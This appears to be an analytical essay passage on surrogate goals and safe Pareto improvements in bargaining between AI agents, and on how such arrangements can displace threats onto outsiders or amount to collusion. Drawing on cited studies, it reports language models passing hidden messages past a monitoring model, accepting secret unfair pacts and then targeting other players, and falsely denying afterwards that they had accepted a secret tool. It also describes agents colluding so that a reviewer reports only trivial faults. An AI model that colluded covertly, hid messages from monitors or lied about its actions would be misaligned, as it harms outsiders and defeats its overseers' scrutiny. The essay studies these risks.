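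If one car in ten has a hidden tracker, the thief fails 15% of the time on average. Stealing any car is then worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 20 − 6 = −0.5 to him, so he steals none.

Visible protection doesn't always move crime to other victims. After a bomb attack on the main Jewish center in Buenos Aires in 1994, police guarded every Jewish institution in the city around the clock. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004) found that car theft fell sharply near the guards but did not change appreciably outside the narrow area they watched. Donohue, Ho and Leahy (2013) re-examined the case in *Do Police Reduce Crime?* and pointed out that police had moved from unprotected blocks to protected ones. Moving police is another way that protecting one person can harm someone else, and it makes the comparison between blocks harder to interpret.

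Threats between AI agents could move more easily than car theft. The increase in thefts in Mexico was concentrated within about 320 kilometers, whereas an AI agent can threaten a firm on another continent as easily as one nearby. The agent would still have to learn what each new target values and how likely that target is to concede, which might slow displacement.

### Ransoms and refusals

Kidnapping is closer to the model, since the kidnapper makes a demand and the other side can refuse. *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) divided countries into three groups by how often they made concessions, and estimated how kidnappers' successes in negotiations affected later kidnappings. Between 2001 and 2013, successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group. Between 1978 and 2013, the figure was 26% to 57%.

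This supports the assumption that a higher chance of concession attracts threats, but it doesn't show how many of the extra kidnappings replaced kidnappings of people from other countries. Some may have added to the total instead.

Other evidence suggests that kidnappers don't choose victims by their governments' policies. New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* reports that citizens of countries that make concessions don't appear to be kidnapped at disproportionately high rates. Once captured, though, they are much more likely to be freed. Jihadist groups freed eight in ten hostages from the European Union, compared with one in four Americans. A kidnapper who seizes whatever foreigner is within reach may learn the hostage's nationality only afterwards. In that case, a government's refusal to pay can't redirect the kidnapping to someone else, and its own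 citizen suffers the consequences.

A country that refuses to pay ransoms can also be harmed when other countries pay them. King's College London's *Uncoordinated International Ban on Terrorist Kidnap-for-Ransom Demands Leaves Citizens at Greater Risk* (2017) argues that refusal by only some countries endangers people of every nationality, because the ransoms that others pay help groups kidnap more people.

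Britain plans to try something similar with ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. On December 3, 2026, the government said it would ban hospitals, schools, councils and operators of critical infrastructure from paying (Martin, 2026, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*). The ban is not yet law, and other businesses could still pay. An expert quoted in ITPro's *Ransomware payments are banned in the public sector* expects attacks to move to the sectors the ban leaves out.

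This closely resembles Bob's commitment to concede less often. If criminals have to choose their victims and believe that hospitals won't pay, patients will be safer, but businesses the ban doesn't cover will be at greater risk. If criminals already attack everyone they can reach, the ban may do those businesses little harm. The Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment* also considered banning all British organizations from paying ransoms. Attackers could still have turned to other countries under that ban.

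### Why a surrogate goal has to be visible

A secret commitment to refuse threats could protect those who haven't made one, just as a hidden tracker protects cars that don't have one. Suppose Alice knows that one of the five shopkeepers concedes only 30% of the time, but not which one. On average they concede 46% of the time, so a threat against any of them is worth 0.46 × 10 − 0.54 × 4 = 2.44 to her, down from 3. If she could earn 2.5 elsewhere, she would leave all five alone. If the commitment were public, she would threaten the other four instead.

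A secret surrogate goal has no such effect, but it doesn't protect Bob either, because it works only if Alice knows it is his. If she has never heard of it, she makes the default threat and his agent responds as it always did. If she knows that one of the five shopkeepers has a surrogate goal but not which one, a surrogate threat against a random shopkeeper succeeds only 10% of the time. She gains 10 if the threat succeeds and loses 3.6 if it fails, so its expected value is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 3.6 = −2.24, and she makes a default threat instead.

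It can be difficult to convince a threatener that an agent cares about its surrogate goal. Baumann observes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that people judge what an agent cares about largely from what it does. An agent that often avoids death evidently wants to live, but a good surrogate goal rarely affects behavior, so there is little evidence of it. The agent could spend resources on the surrogate to prove that it cares, but that would defeat part of the purpose. Baumann hopes developers can instead build AI systems whose goals anyone can inspect.

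Bob also has a reason to keep his agent's surrogate goal secret, because people who learn of it may threaten it. Alice only needs to learn of it after she has decided to threaten Bob and before she chooses which threat to make. If his agent revealed the goal only after receiving a default threat, and could prove that it had held the goal all along, Alice could switch to burning money without having targeted Bob because of the surrogate. This would work best the first time, since she would remember it when choosing her next target and could tell other threateners.

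## When cheaper conflict becomes more frequent conflict

Agents have less reason to avoid a conflict that costs them less. What matters to outsiders is

expected harm = frequency of conflict × harm per conflict.

A surrogate that halves the harm each conflict does to third parties still leaves them worse off if conflict more than doubles. If it cuts the harm by 90%, they are worse off only if conflict becomes more than ten times as frequent. Burning money does them almost no harm, so they have little to fear from more of it. But more threats lead to more concessions, and customers may pay higher prices each time a threat drives a shopkeeper out of the market.

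The militia arrangement between Aliceland and Bobbesia raised the harm per conflict while the countries' demands stayed the same. If their demands rise as well, the desert's inhabitants are harmed much more.

### Raising demands in the desert

The parliaments tell their commissions to treat a fight between militias as a war worth −3 to each country, although it is really worth −1. Suppose the commissions use the true figure instead. If the other country demands the desert with probability p, then

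demanding is worth −1 × p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 − 3p, and

refraining is worth 0 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − p.

These are equal when p = 1/2, compared with 1/4 when a fight counts as −3. So the chance that both countries demand the desert rises from 1/16 to 1/4, and the chance that exactly one does rises from 3/8 to 1/2.

Each country now averages (−1 + 2 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.5, which is less than the 0.75 it would get with armies and no arrangement. The inhabitants average 1/4 × (−12) + 1/2 × (−4) = −5.

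| | Chance that both demand | Aliceland | Bobbesia | Inhabitants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armies | 1/16 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −1 |
| Militias, demands unchanged | 1/16 | 0.875 | 0.875 | −2.25 |
| Militias, both raise demands | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −5 |
| Militias, only Bobbesia raises demands | 1/4 | −0.25 | 1.25 | −6 |
| Leaders, demands unchanged | 1/16 | 1 | 1 | −0.375 |
| Leaders, both raise demands | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

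Both countries are worse off when a fight does less damage. If each country loses c in a fight, the same algebra gives p = 1/(1 + c), and each country's average payoff is 1 − p, or c/(1 + c), which falls from 3/4 when c is 3 to 1/2 when c is 1. A less damaging fight encourages the rival to make more demands, and each country loses more from those demands than it gains from the milder fighting.

The countries therefore have a shared interest in keeping their demands fixed, but each is tempted to make demands more often. If Aliceland still makes a demand only a quarter of the time, Bobbesia can demand the desert every time and average 1.25 instead of 0.875, while Aliceland's average drops to −0.25. The inhabitants do even worse than when both countries raise their demands, because Bobbesia always either takes their land or fights over it.

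A less harmful surrogate could still leave the inhabitants better off despite the increase in demands. Suppose a fight between militias did them h units of harm, and an unopposed seizure did 1 unit, as it does with armies. With raised demands, the average harm would be h/4 + 1/2, which is lower than with armies if h is less than 2, so halving the harm of a war from 10 to 5 would not be enough.

When countries send leaders, raised demands can even help outsiders. A clash of leaders is really worth 1 to each country, while giving way to the other's demand is worth 0. If the commissions knew this and acted on it, both countries would always demand the desert, and their leaders would clash every time. The inhabitants would then lose nothing, whereas they lose 1 whenever a country takes the desert unopposed.

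Conflict also doesn't have to become more frequent when countries lose less by fighting. The Demand Game has other equilibria, in which one country always demands the desert and the other always gives way. If the countries are in one of these, they never fight, and how much they would lose by fighting doesn't affect how often they make demands.

Demands increase because the militia arrangement improves only the outcome of fighting. Sauerberg and Oesterheld look for arrangements that improve the other outcomes in proportion, so that the players' real incentives stay the same. In their version of Chicken, each player gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The arrangement turns every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5, so each player gets −2 if both dare, but swerving when the other dares is worth 3 instead of 1. In the mixed equilibrium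 of both games, each player dares one time in six. The extra value comes from a large concession that one player would never make by default, followed by a payment from the other. Aliceland and Bobbesia have no such source of extra value, so they have to rely on instructions to treat −1 as −3.

AI agents might not follow such instructions reliably. Oesterheld and colleagues worried that a language model may be less likely to give in to a threat it can identify as a surrogate, because carrying out that threat won't really hurt its user. This is one reason the final step of their three-prompt procedure hides the surrogate from the model.

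Threateners can respond to lower costs too. In the model of the five shopkeepers, Alice profits from threatening anyone who concedes more than 28.6% of the time. If a surrogate threat costs her 3.6 instead of 4, the threshold falls to 26.5%, so a shopkeeper who concedes 27% of the time becomes worth threatening. Unlike displacement, this increases the total number of threats.

### Keeping demands where they were

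People with fire insurance may be less careful with candles, a problem economists call moral hazard. DiGiovanni warns that SPIs could create a similar problem. Even if an SPI doesn't change an agent's demands, the agent may have chosen higher demands to begin with because it expected the SPI to make any conflict less harmful.

He distinguishes several properties that an agent's behavior could have, and describes the definitions as provisional. Suppose an agent would bargain with program pᵢ, and the SPI f turns this into f(p)ᵢ. Demand preservation means that both programs ask for the same amount:

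d(f(p)ᵢ) = d(pᵢ),

where d stands for the demands a program makes. Participation independence means that, in addition, the agent would have chosen the same pᵢ if its counterpart had not taken part in the SPI. Foreknowledge independence means that demands are preserved and the agent would have chosen the same pᵢ if it had believed beforehand that its counterpart would not take part.

An agent can satisfy participation independence without satisfying foreknowledge independence. In DiGiovanni's example, the agent demands 60% of a pie whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that the counterpart would refuse. The table compares this agent with some others, each bargaining with Bob's agent, which always asks for half.

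| Agent | Bob's agent takes part | Bob's agent unexpectedly refuses | The agent knew it would refuse | Properties satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks for half | 50% | 50% | 50% | All |
| Counts on a cheap conflict | 60% | 60% | 50% | Demand preservation and participation independence |
| Asks for more only from those who take part | 60% | 50% | 50% | None |
| Has an aggressive design because SPIs are common | 60% | 60% | 60% | All |

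Whenever the agent asks for 60%, the demands add up to 110% and conflict follows. An agent that counts on a surrogate conflict is especially dangerous to outsiders. If Bob's agent unexpectedly refuses to take part, the two fight a real conflict that neither would have started without the SPI. Foreknowledge independence rules this out. DiGiovanni gives a similar reason for wanting it. If other AIs turn out not to use SPIs, giving one to our own AI at least won't have made conflict with them more likely.

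Participation independence does more for Bob than for bystanders. It protects him from an agent that demands more only from those who take part, and this protection gives him a reason to join. Such an agent also causes extra conflicts, but they all take the less damaging surrogate form. Bystanders could still lose from these conflicts if the surrogate harms them.

Bob's agent therefore has a clear reason to insist on participation independence, which guarantees it a bargaining position at least as good as it would have if it refused. DiGiovanni finds the argument for foreknowledge independence less clear, though some researchers consider that property important. If he is right, bargainers may not insist on foreknowledge independence, even though it helps outsiders most.

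The last agent in the table has every property and still causes more conflict. Because SPIs are widespread, its developer built it to ask for 60% instead of half, even from a counterpart it knows will refuse. The properties also don't limit how many disputes an agent gets into, or how much each dispute harms bystanders. The militia arrangement can satisfy all of them and still harm the inhabitants by 1.25 more than armies would.

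In DiGiovanni and colleagues' setting, participation independence holds automatically because agents can't influence each other's choices when they submit their programs. They also assume that agents don't expect others to punish them for being willing to renegotiate. Under assumptions like these, each agent prefers to accept at least a fallback that leaves nobody worse off than giving in completely.

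This fallback makes conflict much less damaging, but it can also remove the reason to give in. One of their examples involves two AI assistants arranging a meeting. Each principal gets 3 from meeting at his own favorite time, 1 from meeting at the other's favorite time, 1 from a third time that neither prefers, and 0 if they don't meet. An assistant that insists on its principal's favorite time normally risks getting 0. If the assistants agree to use the third time whenever they disagree, the worst it can get by insisting is 1, the same as it would get by giving way. Both may then insist every time and usually end up with the third time. That suits the principals well enough, but if the third time is midnight, it doesn't suit the caretaker who has to unlock the building. The original example has no caretaker, but DiGiovanni acknowledges a related problem for the bargainers. He writes that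 one of the algorithms needs reworking because it offers a fallback unconditionally and so invites exploitation.

The order in which an agent makes its decisions may also matter. An agent that adopts a surrogate goal before setting its demands already cares about the surrogate threats that high demands could provoke, so it has more reason to be moderate than an agent that sets its demands before it has any stake in those threats.

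### Caravans, bandits and Nerf guns

Vojtěch Kovařík, an AI researcher, argues that it may be very hard to stop people from becoming more aggressive once SPIs are common. He imagines merchants who send caravans through a forest where bandits rob them. To avoid bloodshed, the merchants commit to having their caravans treat toy weapons, such as Nerf guns that fire foam darts, exactly like real ones. These are the caravan's payoffs:

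| | Bandits use real guns | Bandits use Nerf guns |
|---|---|---|
| Caravan gives in | 3 | 4 |
| Caravan resists | −2 | 9 |

When all bandits carry real guns, giving in is better than resisting. If only a fraction ε still carry real guns, giving in is worth 4 − ε on average and resisting is worth 9 − 11ε. Resisting is therefore better once more than half the bandits have switched to Nerf guns. The merchants can then keep their promise to treat both kinds of gun alike by telling their caravans to resist both.

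Merchants don't have to do this deliberately. A merchant might come to prefer tougher drivers without thinking about why. Or merchants whose drivers happen to be tough might earn more and send out more caravans, until most caravans resist. Kovařík expects similar pressure on people and institutions that use AI agents to deal with each other repeatedly.

In one of Kovařík's models, the bandits give up and become farmers, which would also be good for other travelers. But he notes that the same process could drive out rangers who charge caravans for keeping monsters out of the forest. The caravans would then get a payoff of −1 instead of 3, and anyone else who uses the forest would lose the rangers' protection.

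Bandits who foresee that caravans will resist Nerf guns may keep their real ones, in which case the arrangement never starts. The worst case for everyone is that each side believes it can commit first. The merchants then tell their caravans to resist, the bandits bring real guns, and people get shot, so conflict becomes more frequent without becoming less harmful.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that merchants should make a stronger commitment. They should work out how often a caravan would resist if all bandits had real guns, then have it resist exactly that often. Bandits should use Nerf guns only against caravans that have made this commitment, and a merchant could build a reputation for keeping it. Kovařík agreed that this would solve the problem, but he doesn't know how people could make such a commitment, because a world without Nerf guns might have a very different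 history and it's hard to say what the same merchant would have done in it. He thinks advanced AI systems might be able to make the commitment more easily.

Caspar Oesterheld replied that the requirement was familiar and not always unrealistic. Suppose two people send lawyers to settle a dispute under an SPI, and sign a contract to pay each lawyer only in proportion to the payoffs in the modified game. The lawyers may know that the guns are toys, but they lose money if someone fires one, so a lawyer would have good reason to ignore a client who begged him never to give in.

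The contract doesn't stop a client from hiring a more aggressive lawyer in the first place. Oesterheld recognized this but doubted that clients could easily tell how aggressive a lawyer is, while Kovařík suspected that they are better at it than we realize. Aggressiveness is probably easier to judge in AI agents. Oesterheld and colleagues measured how often language models gave in to threats, and anyone choosing an agent could run the same kind of test and pick the one that gives in least often.

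Oesterheld also sees a danger in decisions people make long before a dispute. DiGiovanni quotes him as saying that if he were going to put an AI in charge of his resources in 20 years, making many decisions differently in the meantime because he expected to use surrogate goals would be a problem. The lawyer example works best for a single dispute in which the representative makes all the decisions that matter.

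### What nuclear rivals did

Political scientists have studied a similar effect between nuclear powers, called the stability–instability paradox. In 1965 Glenn Snyder argued that the more stable the nuclear balance between two rivals is, the less stable peace becomes at lower levels of violence. If both rivals are confident that neither will let a fight turn nuclear, starting a small one looks less dangerous.

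*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009), one of the main statistical tests of the stability-instability paradox, supports it. The study found that the odds of war drop steeply when both states in a pair have nuclear weapons, but that such states take more risks in less intense disputes.

However, Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, found neither effect when they used what they consider more appropriate methods. Pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars, whereas earlier work had implied that they were about 2.7 million times less likely. They were also not significantly more or less likely to have low-level conflicts. Pairs in which only one state had nuclear weapons did have more low-level conflict, apparently because states expand their interests after acquiring them. If surrogate arrangements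 had a similar effect on AI agents, the agents would get into disputes they would otherwise have avoided, and fixed demands would not prevent that.

Part of the difficulty is finding a fair comparison. In *No paradox here*, Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) scored the severity of conflict between pairs of states in each year from 1954 to 2010. The average was 0.25 for the 44 pairs in which both states had nuclear weapons and 0.01 for the 13,813 pairs in which neither did. But most of the non-nuclear pairs are like Tanzania and Turkey, which have little to fight about, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of the weapons.

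Bailo and Goldsmith instead compared each of three nuclear rivalries with an artificial stand-in, a weighted mixture of other pairs of countries with similar histories of conflict. The stand-in for a non-nuclear India and Pakistan is 56.5% Egypt-Israel and 32.4% Greece-Turkey, with two Latin American pairs making up the rest. After 1990, when they count Pakistan as a nuclear state, India and Pakistan had clearly more conflict than their stand-in. China and India had about as much conflict as their stand-in, and North Korea and the United States had less than theirs, though there were only four years of data after North Korea acquired nuclear weapons.

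The paradox held in one of three cases, the one researchers had often used to illustrate it. Bailo and Goldsmith call the evidence for the paradox "very flimsy" in *Ignore the Paradox*, published by E-International Relations.

Even in that case, more conflict may not have meant more harm. India and Pakistan fought wars in 1947–48, 1965 and 1971 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Since testing nuclear weapons in 1998, they have had the Kargil conflict of 1999 and military crises in 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025. More than 1,000 people died in the fighting at Kargil, but more died in battle in 1965 and in 1971. All three wars get the same score for deaths on Bailo and Goldsmith's scale, because its highest category starts at 1,000. Conflict could therefore rise on their scale while total deaths fell. The scale also measures military deaths, so it doesn't show harm to civilians.

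The newest test, Atwell and Logan's *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (2026), is more worrying for outsiders. Atwell and Logan argue that earlier results were mixed because researchers had overlooked indirect conflict. When they added a measure of it, they found that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to fight indirectly. Irregular Warfare Initiative's podcast episode about the study, *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*, gives examples of indirect conflict, including proxy warfare and cyber operations.

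This suggests that a study can miss an increase in conflict if it counts only direct clashes between the rivals. A study of AI agents could miss one in the same way if it counts failed negotiations but leaves out what the agents do to each other's suppliers and customers. The nuclear evidence doesn't prove that the weapons cause proxy wars, since great powers with worldwide interests may be more likely both to build them and to sponsor proxies.

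The nuclear evidence is only loosely relevant to AI agents. Nuclear rivals keep their fights small because they fear a catastrophe, whereas agents with a surrogate arrangement would do so by agreement. The rivals also never promised to demand only what they would have demanded without nuclear weapons. Their record is most relevant to agents that make no similar promise, and even for those agents it is too mixed to show how much more conflict to expect.

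AI agents could also have far more disputes than states do. India and Pakistan have had six major confrontations since their nuclear tests, while the agents of two trading companies could have that many disputes in a morning. A tenfold increase in the number of conflicts would cancel out a 90% cut in the harm from each one. An increase that large is hard to imagine for wars, but not for automated threats over late deliveries.

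## When agents make peace at outsiders' expense

Outsiders can lose from less conflict as well as from more. Two shops that keep undercutting each other earn less than they would like, but their customers pay less. If the shops' AI agents settle the dispute, both shops gain, just as two countries gain by avoiding a war. An observer can't tell from the size of the gain whether it came from ending destruction or from ending competition that helped other people.

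### Two sellers and their customers

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs $4 to supply. Each week 100 people consider buying one. Sixty of them would pay up to $10, and the other 40 would pay up to $7. Competition keeps the price at $6, so everyone buys, and each seller gets half the customers. The sellers' agents also attack each other's websites, which costs each seller $30 a week and customers a total of $40 a week in wasted time.

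The agents could agree to stop the attacks. They could also agree to charge $8, but then only the 60 keener customers would buy.

| | Both sellers | Customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks, price of $6 | $140 | $240 | $380 |
| No attacks, price of $6 | $200 | $280 | $480 |
| No attacks, price of $8 | $240 | $120 | $360 |

Everyone gains when the attacks stop, because the attacks only destroyed things. Raising the price then gives the sellers another $40 but costs their customers $160. Sixty customers pay $2 more each, and the other 40 go without, though they would gladly have bought at $6. If the agents agree both to stop the attacks and to raise the price, sellers and customers together end up $20 worse off than during the attacks.

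The price agreement can also be an SPI. If both sellers charge $8, each earns $120. If only one charges $8, everyone buys from the other at $6, who earns $200 while the first earns nothing. Each seller therefore does better at $6 whatever the other does, so without an agreement both charge $6 and earn $100 each. If both instead tell their agents to charge $8 as long as the other agent has the same instruction, each is certain to earn $120 rather than $100, which is all that Oesterheld and Conitzer's definition requires. An outsider-inclusive SPI would allow the agents to stop the attacks but not to raise the price.

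*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) describes two corporations whose AI systems compete fiercely, each gaining market share at the other's expense. According to the paper, social norms accept this harm as long as the competition benefits consumers and stays within the law. By contrast, the standard for an SPI includes the harm the corporations do to each other but not the effects on consumers.

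The price agreement also differs from the militia arrangement between Aliceland and Bobbesia. The sellers gain only because their customers pay more. The countries gain because each loses 1 instead of 3 by fighting with militias, and they would gain just as much if nobody lived in the desert. Unlike the sellers, bargainers who harm outsiders only as a by-product can look for a surrogate that avoids the harm and still keep their gain.

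Companies were making peace at other people's expense long before AI. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) recounts how the European Commission fined the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million in 2025 for agreeing not to hire away each other's employees, exchanging sensitive commercial information and dividing markets between them. Competing for staff is expensive for employers, but it brings employees better offers. The paper also describes the French mobile phone market, where three operators avoided selling low-cost plans until a fourth company entered in 2012. The three then launched low-cost brands, which suggests how much their earlier restraint had cost customers.

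### What counts as collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of AI agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when we don't want them to. The report mentions SPIs as a possible remedy for miscoordination and conflict, but an agreement that ends a conflict can also be collusion, as the sellers' price agreement is.

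Collusion usually means secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, typically in breach of a law, rule or ethical standard. "Unwanted cooperation" is a broader term. Hammond and colleagues explain that collusion between AIs may lack some features of the usual kind. For example, it can be hard to say that a simple trading algorithm intends anything, and existing laws may not cover what it does.

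Surrogate arrangements have some features of collusion but not others. This table compares the price agreement with three earlier examples.

| | Alice burns money instead of advertising | Countries send leaders instead of armies | Countries use militias instead of armies | Sellers charge $8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the parties commit jointly? | No, Bob can act alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who gains? | Bob, and perhaps Alice slightly | Both countries | Both countries | Both sellers |
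| Which outsiders lose? | The publisher | The arms dealer | The inhabitants | The customers |
| Does the gain come from their loss? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Does it have to be secret? | No | No | No | Only to escape the law |

A surrogate arrangement has to be visible to the other bargainer but not to anyone else, and AI agents may be good at hiding such a deal. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model undetected 26% of the time, even though an equally capable model was watching, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. Current models are much more capable than either of these.

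Some researchers define collusion without mentioning secrecy or intent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a pattern of behavior and its effects. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) uses a more exact definition from earlier work, under which two or more agents collude if each does better than under some baseline and each member of a separate group of victims does worse.

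If we count outsiders as possible victims, the militia arrangement is collusion against the desert's inhabitants, but sending leaders instead of armies is also collusion, because the arms dealer loses sales. We can't distinguish a price-fixing deal from a peace treaty by looking only at who gains and who loses. Hammond and colleagues' definition lets us separate them, since hardly anyone would want a war for the arms dealer's sake, but it requires somebody to decide which cooperation is unwanted.

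Idowu and colleagues call this the boundary problem, and it makes collusion difficult to police. A monitor that blocked every joint commitment would keep the sellers' agents attacking each other, which would cost sellers and customers a total of $100 a week. Detecting excessive prices instead would require knowing that the competitive price is $6 and not $8. Idowu and colleagues warn that in new applications of AI, we may not know what competitive behavior looks like.

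### Why obedience isn't enough

An agent that fixes prices for its owner may be doing what the owner wants. Korinek and Balwit call an AI system directly aligned if its goals are consistent with its operator's, even if it harms others. A socially aligned system pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The two kinds of alignment can diverge because of externalities, which are effects on people who haven't agreed to them and aren't compensated.

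Korinek and Balwit illustrate the difference with Mark, who builds a system to keep people engaged on a social network. The system also makes its users more politically polarized. If this dismays Mark, the system has failed at direct alignment. If he finds out and carries on, the system is directly aligned but socially misaligned, even though its effect on users is the same.

Customers could be worse off if the sellers' agents were more obedient. At the agreed price of $8, each seller earns $120 but could earn $200 by secretly going back to $6. Human cartels often break down because their members secretly cut prices in this way. If both sellers can rely on their agents to follow the joint instruction, the price stays at $8.

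Social alignment also depends on which society is meant. Korinek and Balwit apply the idea to groups of different sizes, from a single company to all of humanity. In their terms, an SPI aligns the agents with a very small society, the bargainers. This is stricter than direct alignment because an agent can't gain at the other bargainer's expense. But the SPI still does nothing for customers.

A socially aligned agent wouldn't have to avoid every externality. Korinek and Balwit think an AI system that creates a lot of value may be worth having even if it displaces some jobs. They also recognize that people disagree about what is best for society, so they ask only that a system not contradict preferences that society generally agrees on. Most people would probably object to the price agreement, but far fewer would object to Bob's surrogate goal on the grounds that a publisher loses a $100 sale.

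Agents can also make a harmful peace against their operator's wishes. Hammond and colleagues point out that many AI safety methods depend on AI systems not cooperating with each other. For example, a company might have one agent write software and another look for faults, and reward each for outdoing the other. If the agents agree that the reviewer will report only trivial faults, both avoid a damaging contest. The company loses the scrutiny it wanted, and outsiders who use the software are exposed to its faults. Better direct alignment would help these users, but it wouldn't help the sellers' customers.

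### Higher prices without a deal

Pricing software can weaken competition even when nobody negotiates. In 2017 many German gas stations began using algorithms that set prices from data such as past prices, competitors' behavior and the weather. According to a 2020 study that Hammond and colleagues summarize, the stations' margins over wholesale prices rose by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with competition. If a station had been earning 10 cents a liter, a 28% increase in its margin would add €1.40 to the cost of filling a 50-liter tank.

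Simulations show how this could happen. Idowu and colleagues describe one in which pricing algorithms that learned by trial and error came to charge more than the competitive price, although they couldn't communicate and nobody had programmed them to collude. Idowu and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which language model agents colluded less when they were more numerous and more varied. Collusion may therefore be less of a risk to customers in crowded markets, but many surrogate arrangements would involve only two parties.

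The German stations' margins show that drivers can end up paying more when sellers compete less, even though the drivers had no part in the change. The stations had no surrogate goals and no SPI, so we can't use their margins to predict how such arrangements would affect prices. Agents that could make binding agreements wouldn't have to find a profitable truce by trial and error.

### Secret pacts in two games

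Zeng and Rudzicz used two four-player games to test whether language models would join a pact against other players, and what then happened to those players.

In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and claim that they match a target card. If the next player challenges the claim, whoever was lying or wrong has to pull the trigger of an imaginary revolver with one bullet in six chambers. In Cleanup, players move around a small grid and score a point for each apple they collect. Apples stop growing if the river becomes too polluted, so somebody has to clean it, which earns no points. Players can also zap a neighbor, which freezes the neighbor for five of the game's 30 steps.

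The experimenters offered a player a secret tool to share with one partner, either a private message channel or a set of strategic hints. They told the player plainly that the tool was unfair to the other players. Refusing carried no penalty, and the partner had to agree separately. Of the 12 models in the main test, ten accepted both tools at least 98% of the time.

The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, refused every time. But when a neutral description left out the unfairness, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. A list of ethical concerns cut acceptance to 16% or less among all the larger models. This matters because a rival who proposes a truce has no reason to mention the outsiders it would hurt.

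Recognizing the unfairness often didn't stop models from accepting. GPT-4.1 acknowledged it in 36 of 40 explanations for accepting. When the experimenters removed the instruction to maximize survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, but it still accepted the channel every time. The eight open-weight models gave the same answers with or without that instruction.

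Newer models were more cautious, but not consistently. When told that the tools were unfair, Claude Sonnet 5 refused both the channel and the hints, while Claude Opus 5 refused the hints but accepted the channel every time. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the channel 6% of the time and the hints 68% of the time. These three models and GPT-5.5 accepted every neutral offer of the channel when the prompt didn't mention an evaluator.

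Zeng and Rudzicz then asked the newer models whether they had accepted a secret tool. They falsely denied it in 72 of 456 cases, and in 65 of those the model had also chosen to keep the tool. Almost all the denials came when the prompt said the observer couldn't check the record. Outsiders who want to know whether agents have made a pact would therefore need to see the records.

Zeng and Rudzicz tested the effects of the pacts by having four small models play series of games, and they introduced the tool partway through. The table gives average scores per game before and after they introduced it.

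| Game and tool | Partners | Other players |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar, channel | 10.33 → 31.80 | 2.99 → 3.06 |
| Liar's Bar, hints | 11.88 → 21.89 | 2.36 → 3.08 |
| Cleanup, channel | 6.79 → 5.87 | 5.54 → 0.32 |
| Cleanup, hints | 6.35 → 6.61 | 6.19 → 0.06 |

The pacts in Liar's Bar resemble the sellers' agreement to stop their attacks. After the channel opened, the partners' challenge rate fell from 98% to 31%, and their scores tripled. Players in this game can gain points without taking them from others, and the other players' scores hardly changed. Zeng and Rudzicz still count the others as victims, because the same models scored higher, averaging 3.89, in the later games of a series without any tool. But the others were already scoring about a point less than in that series before the channel opened, so the pact probably didn't cause the gap.

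In Cleanup, the other two players' average score fell from 6.19 to 0.06 with the hints, while the partners' small gain could easily have been chance (p = 0.567). The four players' combined score fell from about 25 points a game to about 13. In games without a tool, the same two players' scores rose slightly over the same period, so the collapse wasn't part of a general decline.

The partners zapped about as often as before, but they seem to have changed targets. In the games that Zeng and Rudzicz illustrate, partners never zap each other but repeatedly freeze the other two players, sometimes ignoring apples within reach. The pact appears to have moved aggression onto outsiders, much as Bob's commitment to resist threats moved those threats onto his neighbors. The partners gained little or nothing from this, whereas the sellers gained $40 by harming customers.

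The experimenters wrote the hints, which told partners to protect each other and target everyone else. The fall to 0.06 therefore shows what happened when models received this advice, not what they would have chosen without it. Scores fell nearly as far with the channel, where the models wrote their own messages, but the invitation to join had already asked the partner to help target the others. The statistical tests also treat games in the same series as independent, which they aren't, but the other players' losses were too large and consistent for that error to explain.

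Zeng and Rudzicz didn't test an SPI or a surrogate goal. Their pacts were meant to help two players beat the rest, whereas an SPI is meant to help the bargainers avoid a damaging conflict. The results are most relevant to arrangements that cover only some of the agents who could fight. If two of the five shopkeepers made peace with each other, they might turn on the other three.

A pact needed both partners' consent, so one model's refusal could protect the other players. GPT-4.1 accepted the openly unfair hints every time, but it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner in 97% of cases, and Claude always refused, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's attempts led to a pact. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always chose GPT-4.1, and 97% of its attempts led to a pact.

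## How an arrangement can protect outsiders

In those card and apple-picking games, the other players were safe only if their rival happened to ask a partner that refused. An arrangement between AI agents could protect outsiders more reliably by ruling out any outcome that harms them, limiting expected harm, compensating them, giving them a say in the bargain, or letting them sue. Researchers studying SPIs developed some of the tools for this, but for other purposes, so most of the applications below are inferences.

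### No harm in any outcome

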